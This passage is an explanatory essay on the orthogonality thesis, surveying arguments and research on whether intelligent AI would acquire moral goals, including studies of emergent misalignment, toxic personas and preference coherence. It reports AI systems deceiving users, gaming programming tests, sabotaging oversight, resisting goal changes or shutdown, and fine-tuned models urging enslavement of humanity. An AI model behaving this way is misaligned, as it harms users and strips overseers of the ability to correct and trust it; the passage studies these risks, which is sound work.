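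Häggström thinks the closest human equivalent to the maximiser may be a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts would gladly take a pill that ended the craving, whereas the maximiser would refuse one.

### Would it discover that it was wrong?

Some moral realists think that a superintelligent machine would give up paperclips because it would learn better. Their argument is roughly this:

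1. There are moral truths, for instance that suffering is bad.
2. A mind that can master mathematics and physics could discover these truths too.
3. A fully rational mind acts on the moral truths it discovers.
4. So a superintelligent and fully rational machine would stop making paperclips at other people's expense.

They find it hard to believe that a machine could master all of moral philosophy in order to manipulate people and never apply any of it to its own goal. They also point to Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and whose indifference seems irrational even though he has all the facts.

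Bostrom replies that his thesis is about intelligence, which may be only one part of being fully rational. The Tuesday man can be excellent at planning whether or not Parfit is right to call him irrational. Similarly, a machine might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths. *The Domain of Orthogonality* disputes this, arguing that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, they would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a mind could lack moral understanding and still be extremely good at everything else. The steelworks computer doesn't settle this, because it lacks moral understanding but isn't extremely good at anything.

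Häggström calls the realist's hope a tall order because it needs three things to be true together. There must be moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and whoever learns them must be compelled to act on them. Suppose that someone gives the first claim a probability of 80%, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 50% if the other two are. The probability of all three is then

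0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32

Even a fairly confident realist might therefore think the machine would probably keep its goal. The third claim is also much stronger than ordinary motivational internalism, which requires only that a moral judgement give someone some motivation to act on it.

Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom raising the possibility in 2014 that the true morality might be to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it might turn everything within reach, including people, into whatever material feels the most pleasure per kilogram, because human brains would produce less pleasure from the same atoms.

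Yudkowsky has a different reply, which also answers Zhukeepa's comparison with the belief that 51 is prime. A paperclip maximiser need not believe that paperclips are valuable, or that people are not. It only has to work out how many paperclips each action would produce, and it can do that without error. There may be moral truths that make its actions wrong, but it makes no claim that contradicts them.

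A commenter on Armstrong's paper thought that something like philosophical ability might change this. People who think hard about how to make decisions also tend to think hard about what to want, and they dislike arbitrary answers to either question. Perhaps a machine would need this ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and perhaps the ability would lead it to see every goal except pleasure and the avoidance of pain as arbitrary. Another commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help the machine achieve the goal it already had. If it would not help, a machine with a definite goal would have no reason to avoid them. The first commenter suspected that humans have no goals in this strict sense, which may be why philosophy can change what we want.

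### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a paperclip maximiser use "intelligence" in two senses. One is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, which Müller and Cannon accept can go with any goal. The other is general intelligence like ours, which they think a machine would need to escape human control, and which allows people to question their goals. They imagine a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

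Häggström answers that the program could consider both thoughts. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would help it reject that idea. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then the claim that something else is more important is false, and a clever program will see that. If "important" means important by some other standard, such as the Ten Commandments, the program might agree with the claim and still have no reason to care.

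Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference between the two kinds of intelligence by comparing a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. With her wider view, the general may decide to lose a battle to win the war, but this changes her plans and not her final goal. Müller and Cannon also say that a person brought up to care only about paperclips could think again and choose something better. That is probably true, but a real person would also get bored, grow fond of people and want their respect. The maximiser would have no such motives to weigh against paperclips.

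### When learning changes the goal

In the steelworks, the line that defines "value" is separate from everything else. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment, doubts that minds divide so neatly. She rejects the strong form of orthogonality because some of what we call values depends on concepts and ways of thinking that change as a mind learns. She also rejects what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. The standard theories of ideal agency leave the utility function open, so they give no reason to expect such convergence.

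A missionary whose one aim is to please God might stop believing that God exists, even though no rival goal has displaced that aim. A paperclip maximiser could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose its designers defined a paperclip as a piece of steel wire bent in a certain shape, thinking of the ordinary one-gram kind. A kilogram of steel makes 1,000 of those. Once the machine understands atoms, it could use the same kilogram to make about ten billion billion paperclips of a million atoms each, all far too small to hold paper. The definition does not settle whether these count.

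This problem also weakens the first step of Armstrong's case. A commenter pointed out that AIXI, as its inventor defined it, can maximise only a reward that reaches it through its senses. Its description of the world can take any form, so a designer can't specify in advance which part of it represents paperclips. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction and said he would see what he could rescue. A machine whose goal depended only on its sensory signals might get the same reward from a convincing film of paperclips as from real ones.

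*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human values but objects to assuming that a "dumb target" would survive open-ended reflection. Gandhi's pill is a reason to think it would, but the argument works best for an agent that already knows exactly what it wants. An agent that still has to decide what its goal means cannot do so simply by consulting that goal.

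But nothing in these examples pushes a mind towards kindness. The missionary may turn to helping people because he was already fond of them. The maximiser will have to decide whether tiny paperclips count, and knowing about atoms won't make its answer compassionate. Yudkowsky would count the difficulty against the strong form of his thesis if it affected strange goals but not kind ones. Kind goals look at least as vulnerable, since "person" and "suffering" are harder to define than "paperclip".

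*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. What an organism learns therefore depends on what it needs, and intelligence cannot be wholly separate from values. This seems right about animals, but the values in question are the organism's own needs, which don't have to include concern for anyone else. A solitary octopus has such needs too. A machine that needed steel would also have reason to learn a great deal about the world.

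### Does coherence lead to a single goal?

There are two reasons to doubt that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that any sufficiently rational agent will end up like the maximiser, with one goal that it pursues everywhere.

The theorem does not restrict what a utility function can be about. Armstrong notes that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can count as maximising some utility function. Suppose a robot stands at a door and waves at everyone who passes. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it waves at everyone and 0 to all others, the robot maximises utility perfectly. But it has no plans and would not try to stop someone from switching it off. To predict that an agent will gather resources and protect its goal, we need to know that it cares about results in the wider world, which the theorem does not establish.

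An agent may also be able to avoid exploitation without satisfying the axioms. Suppose a machine prefers 100 paperclips to 90 but has no preference between either amount and a box of staples. A trader could swap its 100 paperclips for the staples, and then the staples for 90 paperclips, leaving it worse off. The machine can prevent this by never accepting anything it likes less than something it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap, even though its preferences are still incomplete. A defender of completeness, such as Gustafsson, can object that a rational agent should consider only the options still ahead of it. If the objection fails, advanced agents could have incomplete preferences, and the argument from Gandhi's pill would not apply where a preference is missing. A machine with no preference between wanting paperclips and wanting staples would have no reason to resist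 a change from one to the other.

These doubts weaken predictions that every advanced AI will become single-minded, but they don't affect the claim that a single-minded AI is possible. That claim requires only one coherent example, and counting paperclips satisfies the axioms as easily as adding up suffering did.

### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people seem to doubt something like the orthogonality thesis, though most have never heard of it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments with nearly 4,000 British participants. In one, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as having very low intelligence, and rated him or it on scales from 1 to 7. They gave their ratings again after reading that a breakthrough pill (for Tom) or a breakthrough in machine learning (for OmegaAI) had raised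 this intelligence to a superhuman level. The instructions defined intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they might be.

| Average change in rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of morality | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Motivation to be moral | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The participants expected a cleverer agent to understand morality better, which is reasonable, but they also expected it to care more about helping people, avoiding harm and being fair. They expected this more of OmegaAI than of Tom. The small rise in Tom's trustworthiness could easily be chance, and the evidence that people saw OmegaAI as less dangerous was weak. In another experiment, 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change the agent. They again expected moral motivation to increase, by about the same amount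 for Tom and OmegaAI, but this time they expected both to become more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

Starting from a machine with very low intelligence may have exaggerated the effect. Such a machine might seem unable to care about anything, so some participants may have meant only that a more intelligent one could have motives at all. Myers and Everett also point out that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgements better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and warn that people who attribute it to intelligence itself may trust a powerful system without such training.

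The study suggests that many people would find a paperclip maximiser unnatural before hearing any argument against it, so the feeling that such a mind could not exist is weak evidence that it couldn't. The study cannot show whether the participants are right about possible minds. The same expectation makes more sense for human education. A child who learns that stealing upsets the victim may stop, because most children already mind upsetting people. Telling the steelworks computer more about the hospital's patients would not have this effect, because it has no such motive.

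## AI systems trained on human writing

A single line of code defined the steelworks computer's goal, but nobody writes the goals of today's leading AI systems this way. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Its developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

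Human writing is full of sympathy, guilt and wounded pride, so a program that copies it well will at least reproduce the outward signs of human moral psychology. A program trained to maximize a score does not get this content from the score. The orthogonality thesis does not settle which goals either kind of training is likely to produce.

### Imitation and reward

Steven Byrnes does not think that today's language models are ruthless, but he expects the most advanced future AI to be. He gives his reasons in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imaginary conversation with an optimist that he published in February 2026. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The argument runs roughly like this:

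1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate, by predicting what a skilled person would do and doing the same. Or it may be a consequentialist, which has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.
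3. Imitators are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they copy are not.
4. Consequentialists are ruthless by default, because the search accepts any means that work.
5. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already written, so a superintelligence would have to be a consequentialist.
6. A superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless somebody discovers how to prevent it.

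For the fourth step, Byrnes appeals to the experience of people who built game-playing and planning programs before language models became dominant. He thinks such programs turn mild aims into harsh ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes the aim of maximising the chance that the human is happy, which drugging the human by force would achieve. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He does not object to this in a chess program.

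In a comment below the essay, Byrnes supports the fifth step by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world and left there for thousands of years. For the models to build up new sciences as humanity did, the box would have to contain some way of selecting which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection would have to depend on whether the ideas achieved anything. The influence of human writing would fade as the models learned more from their own results. If each century added as much material as the original human writing, that writing would make up half of the total after one century and 1% after 99 centuries.

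A small share of the material could still have a large influence, since what a mind learns first may affect what it looks for later. Another commenter objected that human inventors are also consequentialists and most are not ruthless, so a good enough imitation of them might be equally harmless. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but not the process by which Joe learned it. He said the model therefore could not apply Joe's way of learning to a subject that nobody has invented yet.

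Later evidence has weakened this part of Byrnes's argument more than any other. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Either imitation can achieve more than Byrnes thought, or reinforcement learning already contributes more than he thought. If reinforcement learning explains the proofs, his argument implies that current models should be getting more ruthless, which researchers can test. He could reply that proving a theorem is still far short of building up a civilisation's knowledge without help.

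### Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks human brains also learn from reward, so he needs to explain why most people aren't ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, from December 2025, he credits an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. When you and another person are paying attention to each other, this drive makes you feel good if they seem pleased and bad if they seem upset. It also works when you only imagine what they would think, so people take pride in following a norm even when nobody is watching.

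An ordinary reward does not have this effect. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, because the button responds only to what the engineer sees. Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts, so a girl who plans to steal money and pictures her mother's face feels bad before she has done anything. Byrnes hypothesizes that the drive comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

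If Byrnes is right, Approval Reward also explains why people are so willing to change their values. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols, and these may include a desire to keep an open mind. Zhukeepa and Smith both hoped that reflection would make people's values converge. On Byrnes's account, this hope may depend on a social drive that a mind without moral psychology would lack.

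The drive does not guarantee kindness, because it depends on whom a person wants to impress. Bartholomew Roberts's pirates presumably wanted one another's approval. One commenter described replacing the imagined audience in their head with a type of fictional character they had chosen. They began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them any more. An AI that could edit its imagined audience might do this much more thoroughly. Byrnes himself has strong doubts about whether Approval Reward would make an advanced AI safe.

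He also thinks Approval Reward holds societies together. He estimates that about 99% of people follow norms partly because they value the norms themselves, and help to expose the few who don't. He points out that a good constitution does not make a deeply corrupt society well governed. If he is right, Kant was too optimistic about his devils, and a society of machines without Approval Reward would also struggle to hold together.

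Language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. Some pessimists call this behaviour fake or brittle. Byrnes takes no side, since he doubts that language models will ever lead to human-level general intelligence. He is much more confident that systems that learn mainly from reward will lack this drive unless programmers put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

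### Could concern arise by itself?

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy may need no special drive because it follows from the way brains learn to predict reward. A brain has to learn which situations are good or bad for it, and it represents other people's situations with many of the same concepts as its own. When it learns that its own injuries are bad, it therefore tends to judge other people's injuries as bad too.

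A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a machine predicts a reward of a for any injury it perceives, plus a further b if the injury is its own. Its own injuries each cost it 10, so it learns that

a + b = −10

but nothing in its experience yet separates the two numbers. If it starts with both at zero and adjusts them equally, it ends with −5 for each. When it sees somebody else get hurt, it predicts a loss of 5, which is a crude form of affective empathy.

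But the machine then loses nothing when the other person is injured. As it sees more injuries, a will move to 0 and b to −10, and the empathy will disappear. Evolution could have preserved such an error in animals that benefited from it, which would help explain why empathy is common among them. A machine that kept improving its predictions would lose its empathy unless something else, such as an innate drive, maintained it.

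The steelworks computer ranks its options only by how many paperclips they would produce. This counts against the hopeful argument that any mind with a goal must develop a kind of morality in order to rank its options and decide which risks are justified. Giving a machine many goals might still restrain it, by making drastic plans hard to settle on. If each extra goal doubled the work of weighing them all, a thousand goals would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. But a practical machine would presumably approximate, as people do.

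### Have the models grasped the good?

The AI safety researcher known as davidad argued in a 2026 conversation, published as *Dialogue*, that leading language models have grasped what it means to be good, "rather than merely mirroring human values". He was speaking with Gabriel Alfour, who wants to slow AI development down. He thinks the change happened somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In his view, goodness is a natural abstraction, a concept that fits the world so well that very different minds would arrive at it. He compares it to integration in mathematics, where he would expect aliens to have much the same methods as we do.

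When he was younger, davidad believed that a mind superhuman in every other way would also be superhuman at morality. He later concluded from programs like AlphaZero, which play board games brilliantly and do nothing else, that a system can be good at strategy without being good at morality. He still thinks so, but he now believes that the most efficient way to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. He therefore accepts that an amoral superintelligence is possible but thinks it would be harder to produce than he once assumed.

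His evidence comes largely from talking to the models. He thinks that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer tests can't capture what they notice. Alfour distrusts this method, arguing that anyone who spends that long with a source of opinions will start to judge by its standards. Someone who has stopped noticing a model's deceptions may only have reached the limit of their ability to spot them.

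Alfour also expects an understanding of the good to help with questions about abortion, raising children and what an all-powerful ruler should do, much as mathematics gives exact solutions to whole classes of problems. He finds that the models' answers contradict one another and depend heavily on the wording of the question. davidad points out that people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone formalised the integral.

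Byrnes and davidad agree that current models often deceive their users. davidad blames the heavy use of reinforcement learning to teach coding, which he thinks has led the models to associate coding with amorality. So although he is far more hopeful than Byrnes, he too suspects that reward can wear away what the models learned from people.

A model trained on a lot of moral writing would sound wise to davidad whether or not goodness is a natural abstraction. A better test would be to train models only on the writings of a society that approved of slavery and see whether the cleverer ones rejected slavery. Even that would show only what the models understood, and a reader commented that a model, like the amoralist, "may know what good means but not care".

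### Models that turn into villains

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally brought out a much darker side of what a model learns from human writing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. As they expected, the model began to write insecure code, but it also recommended enslaving humanity and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. This suggests that the model was responding less to the code than to the kind of character who would give a customer insecure code without saying so.

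*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. When the researchers asked a model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. To find the cause, they used a tool that broke down the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and strengthened each one in the original model.

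Wang and colleagues found that the feature with the most control over misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o misbehave in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. They think a language model learns to play many characters from its training text, and that training it on bad answers strengthens the characters most likely to give them, along with those characters' other habits.

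*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this work on four models that anyone can download. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model raised the rate to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text that most activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

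Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. Training on a villain's replies therefore seems more dangerous than training on descriptions of villains, although the AI's phrasing may also have contributed.

These models are poor examples of minds without moral psychology. One of them produced the statement "One world, one people, all worshipping me" after researchers strengthened one of its features. A paperclip maximiser would want worship only if it led to more paperclips. The motives in the statement resemble those of Milton's Satan, which are human motives inverted. But the experiments were also more likely to find malice than indifference. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so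 a ruthless planner that gave polite answers could have scored zero.

Misaligned models are not very coherent either. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. An AI judge rated the models' answers to open questions from 0 (least aligned) to 100 (most aligned).

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
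|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Costa and Vicente also had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The characters also became less likely to give the same answer twice. Across the four models, a measure of this consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning in general.

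### Steady choices and erratic mistakes

Ordinary models look more coherent, at least when they choose between two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two events they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 events, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three choices formed a circle of the kind the dean exploited. Random choices would form a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found few circles in economic choices, although irrelevant details could affect what the models chose.

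Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to be strongly averse to gaining power by force. They also ranked futures lower if those futures reversed their strongest preferences, which is a faint sign of reflective stability. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show current models actively resisting change.

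The larger models' preferences were also more alike. davidad would expect this if the models were converging on the same natural abstraction, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it happened because the models were trained on much of the same text. Humans wrote all of it, so the agreement is weak evidence about what other minds would value.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If a model prefers a new vaccine to a new park, it should also prefer a better vaccine to the same park. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed on a given statement and alternative if improving the statement never made the model less likely to choose it.

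| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was not the most consistent. The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the results make it doubtful that coherence simply grows with model size.

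Consistent choices may also have little to do with motives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured seven models' preferences well enough to predict 94% of their further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if their piece won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. AI judges with no information about the sponsor preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcomes 51% of the time, no better than chance.

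The models could have done better, because judges preferred their results 77% of the time when the researchers urged them to try hard. They may not have treated the sponsor as real, although they did write worse for a harmful cause. An agent that wanted its favourite outcomes would have had a reason to try. These models show orderly preferences when asked, but those preferences fall short of goals that they act on.

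Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence in a model's mistakes instead. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They started from a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose two machines are supposed to set a thermostat to 20 degrees. The first sets it to 23 every time, so its bias is 3 and its average squared error is 9, all from bias. The second alternates equally between 17 and 23. Its average setting is correct, so its average squared error, also 9, comes entirely from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

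Researchers tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Model size had mixed effects. In one family, bigger models became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

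This is partly because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. If an improved machine cuts its squared bias from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, even though its answers vary less. Averaging many answers to the same question also reduced the variance, roughly in proportion to the number of answers. A team of models that checked its own work might therefore be steadier than any member, although it could not undo actions it had already taken in the world. The tasks mostly had known right answers that the models had learned to aim for, so the results provide little evidence about a model that had learned the wrong aim.

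Mazeika's team and Hägele's team can both be right, because a system can have consistent goals and still make inconsistent mistakes. A chess player, for example, may want to win every game and still blunder in a different way each time.

### What reward brings out

Byrnes's prediction concerns future systems that learn mostly from reward, and today's experiments offer only a limited preview of them. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it high scores for wrong answers about health, law, cars and code. As training continued, it gave more malicious answers to unrelated questions. In its reasoning it sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

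A reward score contains far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the villainous character was already in the model and that the reward only had to bring it out. If so, reward can both dilute what a model has learned from people and select the worst of it. Such a model would be cruel in a recognisably human way, at least until it had learned much more from reward than from human writing.

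Another of their experiments comes closer to what Byrnes fears. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on the main test for malice, but they deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage attempts to oversee them. One would expect this if "it's bad to lie" had turned into "it's bad to get caught lying". Yet the toxic persona feature had become more active in these models too, so they may partly have been imitating a human villain.

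The damage is easy to undo for now. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all its malicious answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. davidad had cited emergent misalignment in support of his view, arguing that if the effects of a little bad training spread widely, those of a little good training might too. This recovery fits that idea. It also means that neither the malicious persona nor the helpful one is very firmly fixed. In Byrnes's sealed box, the models would have to choose their own training examples, and their choices would depend on what they had become by then.
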